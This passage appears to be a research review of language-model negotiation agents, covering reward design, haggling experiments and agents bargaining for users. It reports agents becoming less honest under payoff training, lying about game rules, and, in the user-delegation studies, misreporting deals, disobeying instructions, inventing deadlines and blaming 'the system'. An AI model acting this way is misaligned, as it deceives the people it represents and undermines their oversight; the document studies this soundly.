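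Most of this improvement came from reaching more deals. The agreement rate rose from 6.8% to 96.4% between copies of the model, and from 13.3% to 76.5% with people. In games with people that ended in a deal, scores did not improve over the rounds. This is partly because the average score in the first round was 0.4, so any game in which a player scored a point passed the selection filter, even if that player had done badly. When training rewarded only the lead over the other side, it produced no improvement against GPT-4, and in early tests the models routinely failed to agree with people.

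Over the same training, the share of messages that GPT-4 flagged as false or inconsistent fell from 27% to 6%. This share includes false statements about an agent's values, impossible proposals, and proposals that broke an earlier agreement. The untrained model often invented items or got its own values wrong, so much of the fall could reflect fewer mistakes rather than greater honesty. The result does show that a model can raise its score considerably without learning to deceive, at least while it still has basic errors to fix.

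### Training on joint value

Cao and colleagues compared the two rewards directly. Their agents learned in pairs, under the random turn limit described earlier. Some could see each other's proposals, some could exchange strings of arbitrary symbols, some could do both, and some could do neither. With symbols alone, an agent had to decide whether to accept a proposal it couldn't see. The table shows the share of the highest possible joint value that each pair achieved.

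| What the agents could exchange | Trained on own points | Trained on joint value |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| Symbols only | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| Proposals and symbols | 0.87 | 0.92 |

Selfish agents used binding proposals well. When they had only proposals, the middle half of their results lay between 0.81 and 0.95. They gained nothing from the symbols and mostly repeated the same one. Agents trained on joint value used the symbols to communicate. Cao and colleagues trained a separate program to guess the agents' values from their messages, and it got the second agent's values right 81% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The second agent had learned to announce its values, and the first had learned to work out the division.

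Honest messages account for only 0.04 of the rise from 0.75 to 0.99. Agents trained on joint value reached 0.95 without communicating, partly because one agent can take everything that is worth something to it.

An agent that counts the other side's points as its own is also easy to exploit. In another experiment, Cao and colleagues trained one selfish agent in a community of ten others, some selfish and some trained on joint value. When the selfish agent could tell its partners apart, it got at least 95% of its maximum score against the joint-value agents in every setting. Their reward did not depend on how evenly the points were shared.

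Liao and colleagues found that joint-value training also works for language models, including when they negotiate with people. Out of a maximum of 19, their model's average joint score rose from 0.7 to 12.1 with a copy of itself and from 4.6 to 11.6 with people. The models often told each other their exact values, and 89.6% of games between copies ended in a Pareto-efficient deal, compared with 38.0% of games with people. The people were also paid for the joint score, so the study doesn't show how such an open agent would do against someone trying to maximize their own score.

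### Training language models to haggle

Two recent studies trained language models to haggle over prices, using their own payoff as the reward. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B as a buyer or as a seller against a fixed, untrained copy. The reward was the agent's share of the surplus, or zero if there was no deal. They used two algorithms, GRPO and CISPO. Both compare 16 attempts at the same negotiation, but they limit the size of each update differently.

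The trained side knew the other side's price limit. This knowledge had put untrained models at a disadvantage, but training turned it into an advantage. Training also made that side less honest, as scored by a judge model on a 0-to-4 scale.

| Trained side | Algorithm | Change in its share of the surplus, deals only | Change in its honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer | GRPO | +45 points | −0.35 |
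| Buyer | CISPO | +46 points | −0.36 |
| Seller | GRPO | +35 points | −0.44 |
| Seller | CISPO | +47 points | −0.72 |

The seller trained with CISPO pushed the average price slightly above the buyer's limit. The untrained buyer, which had averaged 63% of the surplus against an untrained seller, now lost money on average. This could happen only because the buyer was willing to bid more than the item was worth to it. The seller's aggression also lowered its deal rate by 28 percentage points compared with before training, while the GRPO seller's rate fell by 13 points.

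The new habits carried over badly to negotiations in which neither side knew the other's limit. The trained sellers still got much higher prices in the deals they closed, but their average payoff fell by 0.10 of the surplus with GRPO and 0.28 with CISPO, probably because they lost deals. This is the study's closest test of unfamiliar conditions, since the agents always faced the same base model.

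Miceli-Barone and colleagues also trained one model to play both roles against itself. Prices mostly moved in the seller's favor instead of settling at an even split, and the two sides closed fewer deals. With CISPO, when only the buyer knew the seller's limit, the total payoff fell from 0.90 to 0.83 of the available surplus. A deal was always possible, so the lost value came from talks that should have succeeded.

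The fall in honesty is harder to interpret than the fall in payoff. In one negotiation over salt, the trained seller opened with a polite message about finding a fair price, much like the untrained seller's, but asked for $7.00 when the buyer's limit was $6.17. The judge gave the trained seller 0 for honesty and the untrained one 2. The trained seller may have made a false claim in the second and final round, or the judge may have treated the high price itself as dishonest. The size of the fall also depended on the researchers' choice to replace each payoff with its rank among the 16 attempts. When they used the payoffs directly, the CISPO buyer's fall in honesty halved to 0.18, while the GRPO buyer's stayed at 0.30.

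Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, trained two sizes of Qwen3 in two stages. The models first imitated negotiations between copies of DeepSeek-R1, then practised against GPT-4.1 for a reward. The researchers tested them against GPT-4.1 and against o3-mini, which they had not met in training. The table shows the larger model's results as a seller when a deal was possible. (The ranges cover both model sizes and all price levels.)

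| Stage | Deals with GPT-4.1 | Share of surplus per deal | Deals with o3-mini | Share of surplus per deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 97.3% | 39.4% | 94.5% | 33.2% |
| After imitation | 49.3% | 51–68% | 41.0% | 51–68% |
| After practice | 99.0% | 40.2% | 95.5% | 37.8% |

Bergemann and colleagues describe the two stages as working against each other, because imitation taught the models to hold out for good terms while practice taught them to close deals. They attribute this to the reward, which is zero for walking away and positive for almost any deal.

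For the larger seller, practice looks more successful if failed talks count as zero. Multiplying the two rates gives an average payoff against GPT-4.1 of about 38% of the surplus before training, at most 34% after imitation, and 40% after practice. Against the unfamiliar o3-mini, the figures are 31%, at most 28%, and 36%. The seller was too selective after imitation, and practice corrected that.

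A bias towards closing deals can't explain the smaller model's results as a buyer. Against GPT-4.1, imitation improved both its deal rate and its share, raising its average payoff from 12% to 28% of the surplus. After practice, it got only 20.4% of the surplus per deal, so its average payoff must have fallen even if it closed every deal. Training on payoff may have reduced payoff because up to 1.5 of the 2.5 points in the reward came from well-formed commands and consistent offers, but the study did not test this.

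The reward also did nothing to discourage losing deals, because selling below cost earned zero for payoff, the same as walking away. When no price suited both sides, the smaller seller made deals with o3-mini in 4.0% of talks before training, 0.25% after imitation and 6.5% after practice. Subtracting the walk-away value from the payoff would address this. If A can get 4 points elsewhere, accepting 3 would then earn −1 and leaving would earn 0. The researchers suggest an explicit penalty for losing deals. They did not measure honesty.

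### Cooperating without being exploited

Agents trained to maximize their own points tend to demand too much, while those trained to maximize joint value give too much away. Two research groups have looked for something in between.

*Safe Equilibrium Policy Optimization for Strategic Agent Policies* (Arumugam, Manku and Dhanda, 2026) subtracts three penalties from an agent's payoff, one for what aggressive opponents gain at its expense, one for harmful collusion, and one for wider harms such as failed talks. In one of the paper's games, two players divide books, hats and balls that each values privately. In each of four rounds, both players state their demands at the same time, without messages, and get what they ask for if the pool can cover both demands. The models first imitated scripted strategies and then trained against fair, reciprocating and conceding scripts. The paper measured how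 exploitable the models were by playing them against two greedy scripts.

| Model | Stage | Average payoff | Greedy opponents' advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | Untrained | 6.04 | 0.06 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | After imitation | 7.05 | 6.03 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | After penalty training | 10.93 | 0.14 |
| Qwen 3.5-4B | Untrained | 6.71 | 0.78 |
| Qwen 3.5-4B | After imitation | 5.41 | 1.72 |
| Qwen 3.5-4B | After penalty training | 5.94 | 2.86 |

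The method worked well for Gemma and badly for Qwen, which had trouble stating its demands in the required format. Gemma's figures come from its best saved version, and even there the rate of failed talks fell only from 70% to 60%.

It isn't clear that the penalties caused Gemma's improvement. If two attempts earn 6 and 8 and both lose 3 for exploitability, they are still 1 below and 1 above their average, so the training algorithm makes the same update as it would without the penalty. Arumugam and colleagues recognize this problem and say they recalculate exploitability for each attempt. But their published algorithm subtracts one shared penalty from all attempts, and the penalty still cancels out when the algorithm compares scores round by round. A version trained on payoff alone would show whether the penalties helped, but they report none for this game. They also report no results against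 new opponents.

*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) used repeated games so that agents could reward cooperation and punish greed. In one game, two agents divide ten coins each round. Each draws a private hand of rock, paper or scissors, and each coin is worth 10 to the agent with the winning hand and 1 to the other. Each agent sends one message and then states how many coins it wants. If they ask for more than ten in total, they share the coins in proportion to their demands.

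Their method, Advantage Alignment, keeps the agent's own payoff as the reward but changes how strongly training reinforces each move. Let $a_t$ be how much better than expected the agent does following its move in round $t$, and $b_t$ the same for the other side. The weight on the move is

$$a_t + \beta\gamma\, b_t \sum_{k<t} \gamma^{\,t-k} a_k,$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the effect and $\gamma$ gives recent rounds more weight. Suppose both equal 1, and a move costs the agent 1 point and brings the other side 3. If the agent's earlier rounds went 2 points better than expected, the weight is $-1 + 3 \times 2 = 5$, and training reinforces the generous move. If they went 2 points worse, the weight is −7, and training discourages it. The calculation needs the other side's payoffs during training, but the finished agent plays without them.

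The table shows average payoffs per round for agents built on Qwen2.5-7B. The best possible average for a pair is 50 each.

| Agent's training | Other side's training | Agent's payoff | Other side's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own points | Own points | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Joint value | Joint value | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Joint value | Own points | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
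| Advantage Alignment | Own points | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment | Joint value | 44.9 | 37.1 |

Agents trained with Advantage Alignment earned less with each other than full cooperation would have given them, but they did better against greedy partners than fully cooperative agents did. The pattern was similar in a version with books, hats and balls, where the values were public and the agents couldn't talk. Pairs of trained agents averaged 109.8 points each, compared with 82.5 for agents that always demanded everything. Against an agent that always demanded everything, the trained agents got 82.0, while an agent that always cooperated got 68.3.

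Piche and colleagues also trained new agents to beat fixed opponents. Those trained against Advantage Alignment agents learned to cooperate, but one trained against GPT-OSS-120B, which was set to reason only briefly, learned to cheat. For instance, it would claim that scissors beat rock and that it should therefore get the coins, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted this.

Agents rewarded for their own points and trained against copies of themselves had behaved differently. They reported their hands truthfully and then demanded every coin. Lying would have gained them little, because the other side was going to demand everything too. Whether payoff training teaches an agent to lie therefore seems to depend partly on whether its training partner acts on false claims in ways that earn the agent more points.

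The method is not yet reliable. Two of the eight training runs still produced greedy agents, and all three attempts with another model, Olmo3 7B, broke down. An agent that considers how its opponent responds or learns also does not necessarily cooperate. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), language-model agents steered learning opponents towards results that favored the agents themselves. Advantage Alignment also depends on repeated play. When agents divide a pool only once, the game ends when they agree, so an agent that later discovers it was misled has no further round in which to respond.

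## Bargaining on behalf of a person

The training methods above need a numerical value for every item, because a program has to score each deal. Most other experiments also give the agent its valuation in the prompt. A person who sends an agent to bargain rarely has a value for every item. They may know that they want the hats most, but not how many books they would take in place of one. The agent has to learn the person's valuation from them, and it can get this wrong before it makes an offer.

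### Learning what the person wants

In the running example, the person A represents values a book at 1 point, a hat at 3 and the ball at 1. Suppose this person mentions in a short chat how much they enjoy reading, and A concludes that a book is worth 2 points, a hat 1 and the ball 2. A bargains for the three books, gives up the rest, and records the deal as worth 6 points. The deal is worth only 3 points to the person and 4 to B, for a total of 7 out of a possible 14.

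Tougher bargaining wouldn't fix this. An agent that also won the ball would record 8 points, while its person got 4 and B got 2. The agent chooses a share $x$ to raise $\hat{v}_A \cdot x$, where $\hat{v}_A$ is its estimate of the person's values, but the person receives $v_A \cdot x$. This error adds to any mistake about what the other side wants.

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) tested this step with real people. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and spent about five minutes telling Claude, the company's language model, what they liked to read. Agents built on Claude then pitched, haggled and traded on an open trading floor. Each participant also ranked ten books, so the researchers could compare that ranking with the agent's.

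The two orders agreed on 61% of pairs. Ten books make 45 pairs, so an agent got about 27 right on average, compared with 22 or 23 by chance. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for such a short conversation, but a trade benefits both people only if both agents are right. If two agents swap books, each believing its person will prefer the new one, and each is independently right 61% of the time, both people are better off in only 37% of swaps. The real losses may be milder, because an agent is probably most often wrong about books its person likes almost equally.

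The agents traded well. Anthropic found that the market fell short mostly because the agents lacked information about the people they represented. Experiments that give agents exact values can't detect this problem.

An agent can also judge a person's taste correctly and still buy the wrong thing. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), an earlier market for employees' belongings, an agent bought someone the same model of snowboard they already owned. The interviews had lasted less than ten minutes, and nobody could correct the agents once trading began. A list of points per unit wouldn't have prevented this purchase, because a second snowboard would score the same as the first.

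### When the person can step in

An agent that can ask questions while negotiating may be able to fill such gaps. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) introduces PRESENT, a framework for comparing the same negotiations with and without a user.

Each model bargained with a copy of itself. In the condition without a user, both agents had their private information in the prompt. In the condition with a user, one agent had to get its private information from a simulated person, played by GPT-5.6 Terra. The user gave instructions before the negotiation, answered questions during it, and had to approve any deal, but couldn't see the messages between the agents. Each of the eight models played each of the seven games 100 times under each condition, for 11,200 runs.

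| Game | What the two sides divide | Payout change with a user |
|---|---|---|
| Buy-Sell | Price of one good | +35.8% |
| Ultimatum | $100 | +25.9% |
| Service Contract | Hourly rate | +19.2% |
| Bike Sale | Price of a bicycle | +12.4% |
| Car Sale | Price of a used car | +1.4% |
| CaSiNo | Food, water and firewood | +1.0% (not significant) |
| Deal or No Deal | Books, hats and balls | −0.7% (not significant) |

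The average gain was 13.7%. Pan and colleagues attribute the two exceptions to the structure of the games. Both involve several kinds of item and private valuations, so an agent needs to find trades that help both sides as well as bargain aggressively. In the other five games, the payoffs from any deal add up to a fixed total, so bargaining more aggressively can be enough.

Much of the 13.7% gain probably came from the other side's share. Only one side had a user in these runs. With a fixed total, two users couldn't both gain this way unless their agents also avoided failed negotiations.

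The average also combines payoffs that are measured differently. A car seller's payoff is the whole price, so an extra $100 on an $11,000 car raises it by less than 1%. A bicycle seller's payoff is only the part of the price above $650, so a price of $710 instead of $700 raises it by 20%.

In Deal or No Deal, the average change in payouts was near zero, but payouts fell significantly for Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.7 Plus, and rose significantly for GPT-5.6 Luna.

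### Advice or information

Two further conditions limited what the user did. A passive user replied to everything with a fixed phrase such as "I'll leave it to you". An opening-only user gave normal instructions at the start and was passive after that. The last two columns show how often an agent committed at least one of the kinds of misconduct described in the next part.

| Condition | Payout change | Misconduct towards the user | Misconduct towards the other side |
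|---|---|---|---|
| No user | n/a | n/a | 2.6% |
| Passive user | −0.3% | 8.6% | 3.7% |
| Opening-only user | +7.0% | 8.8% | 4.1% |
| Full user | +13.7% | 14.3% | 5.5% |

The payout gain therefore requires a user who says something useful, and about half of it comes from the first conversation. But the valuation isn't the useful part of what the user says. In a follow-up with four of the models, Pan and colleagues gave the agent the private information directly and kept the user, and the gain was 24.2%, compared with 24.0% for the same models with an ordinary user.

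The gain more likely comes from bargaining advice. In one campsite negotiation, the simulated user told its agent to open with a strong demand, give up water before food or firewood, and keep the exact values private. The simulated user was itself a language model, and a real person might give worse advice. The gain also varied with the model playing the user. In the Ultimatum game, three agent models gained 24.9% on average when GPT-5.6 Terra played the user and 10.8% when Claude Sonnet 5 did.

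Instructions from real people had less effect in Project Deal. Sellers who asked for aggressive bargaining got about $6 more per item, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher. Once Anthropic accounted for the higher asking prices, the remaining effect wasn't statistically significant. Buyers who asked for aggressive bargaining didn't pay less. A general request to be tough may guide an agent less than a specific opening demand and an order of concessions.

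### Firmer positions

On average, agents' opening demands were 0.30 standard deviations more extreme when they bargained for a user than when they acted alone. In Deal or No Deal, however, their opening demands were 0.47 standard deviations milder with a user, possibly because of the users' instructions. In one run, the user told the agent to ask for both hats and the ball and to offer all three books, a demand worth 7 of the agent's 10 points. An agent acting alone might have started higher. Across all the games, Pan and colleagues found that more extreme openings were associated with higher payouts (a median correlation of 0.39).

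Agents with a user also conceded in smaller steps in six of the seven games, and in larger steps in the seventh, CaSiNo. The measure divides an agent's total concession by the number of offers after its first, so an agent that gives up 4 points scores 1 if it makes four later offers and 2 if it makes two. Agents made 5.0 offers with a user and 2.9 without. Much of the apparent firmness therefore came from longer talks, and the agents didn't necessarily hold out for more in the end.

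The clearest change was that agents more often presented a flexible preference as a fixed demand, doing so in 17.35% of runs with a user, compared with 2.92% without. One user said that a figure was a target that could be given up and warned the agent not to make up a tighter limit, but the agent told the other side that the figure was "non-negotiable".

Pan and colleagues don't count this as misconduct, because it can be a legitimate negotiating tactic. But it barely correlated with payout (0.08) and could do real damage in the item game. Suppose A's person wants the hats and would also like a book and the ball. If A's agent declares all four units non-negotiable, B is left with two books, worth 4 points. If B can get 5 elsewhere, B should leave, even though A's person would have been content with just the hats.

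### Misconduct towards both sides

A judge model, GPT-5.6 Sol, checked the transcripts for false or misleading statements, invented urgency and promises about things outside the negotiation. The share of runs with misconduct towards the other side roughly doubled when the agent had a user, from 2.6% to 5.5%. Most of the misconduct was wrong statements about the state of the talks, such as describing a $200 increase in an offer as $1,000. Longer talks, which give an agent more chances to make such mistakes, accounted for only about a third of the rise.

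Misconduct towards the user occurred in 14.3% of runs. Agents misreported the negotiation in 13.0%, claimed to have done something they hadn't in 3.3%, and invented urgency in 2.5%. Claude Haiku 4.5 did at least one of these things in half of its runs, and GPT-5.6 Terra did in 1.6%. The seven models other than Haiku averaged about 9%.

In one case, an agent negotiated over three books, two hats and a ball for a user who valued the hats and the ball the same as A in the running example. The other side offered both hats, worth 6 points. The agent told its user that the offer was both hats and the ball, worth 7, and the user agreed. The agent then noticed its mistake in its private reasoning, but when it asked for final approval, it told the user that "the system" was asking it to confirm a different split. The user saw the correct terms and refused, so a deal that might have suited both sides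 didn't close.

Pan and colleagues present this as a failure to admit an error. It could also be confusion, because by the time the agent wrote that message, it was again reasoning as if it had accepted the wrong split.

In a case that is harder to excuse, two agents were dividing $100, and one user told their agent to offer the other side $42 and accept $43 only if the other side refused. The agent promised to do so, but accepted $43 at once and reported that the other side had "held firm". The other user had already told their agent to settle for $41 if necessary, so an offer of $42 would probably have worked.

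Agents also invented deadlines. In a campsite negotiation, an agent said it would finalize the deal unless its user objected within two minutes, and the user accepted. The game had no such limit, and the agent noted in its own message that 36 actions remained.

For every type of misconduct, the correlation with the agent's payout was close to zero. Even when the user was passive, agents misled them in 8.6% of runs. One agent told its passive user that it would make a counteroffer, but accepted the existing offer instead and blamed the system.

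### How much approval protects the person

When Pan and colleagues removed the final approval in the follow-up tests, misconduct towards the user fell from 13.4% to 4.3% of runs. An agent has to describe the deal when it asks for consent, so removing the request also removes an opportunity to describe the deal falsely. The drop therefore doesn't mean that approval is harmful. Letting the user read the agents' messages left the rate almost unchanged, at 13.9%.

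In the hats case, the user spotted the error because the software attached the exact terms to the approval request. In the $43 case, the terms were correct, but the account of how the agent had reached them was false. A user would have needed the transcript to notice that the agent had never offered $42.

A person also has to be willing to overrule the agent. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) reports a trial in which 50 professional analysts did a statistical analysis with an AI agent. 86% of the time, the analysts chose the option that the researchers had randomly assigned the agent to favor. The trial didn't involve negotiation, but the analysts faced questions with more than one reasonable answer, as people often do when choosing between two acceptable divisions.

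### A disadvantage that people didn't notice

Project Deal tested whether people can tell when a weaker agent has represented them. In December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees each received a $100 budget and told Claude what they would sell or buy and at what prices. Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel. Two used only Claude Opus 4.5, then its most capable model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. The agents never checked back with the people they represented. People exchanged the goods from only one version, in which the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

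In the mixed markets, people with Opus agents each completed about two more deals than people with Haiku agents. For items that sold in at least two versions of the market, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These gaps are large relative to the median price of $12. One broken folding bike sold for $38 when a Haiku agent represented the seller, and for $65 to the same buyer when an Opus agent did.

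The participants' ratings didn't reflect this. On a seven-point scale with 4 as the midpoint between unfair to one side and unfair to the other, Opus deals averaged 4.05 and Haiku deals 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 with Haiku. If people had no preference, a split at least that uneven would occur about a third of the time.

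Baronchelli (2026), in *Who governs the swarm?*, suggests that people could see the deal they got but not the one they might have got. That would be true of most people who use such an agent, but it can't fully explain this survey's results, because Anthropic showed participants the results of all four markets before asking for their opinions. A difference of a few dollars may be hard to notice when the bundles contain different goods. A deal can also seem fair without being the best one available. For example, the 5–5 split seems fair to both sides, even when both could get more from a 6–8 split.

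In both market experiments, Anthropic tested its own models on its own staff, and the Project Deal participants were volunteers. People who work with Claude may explain their wishes to it more clearly than others would. They were also trading with colleagues, and one asked for friendly bargaining so as not to seem like "a haggler" at work. Because Anthropic assigned the models at random, the comparison between Opus and Haiku is sound for this group, but the gap between them could be larger or smaller when agents bargain for strangers with more at stake.
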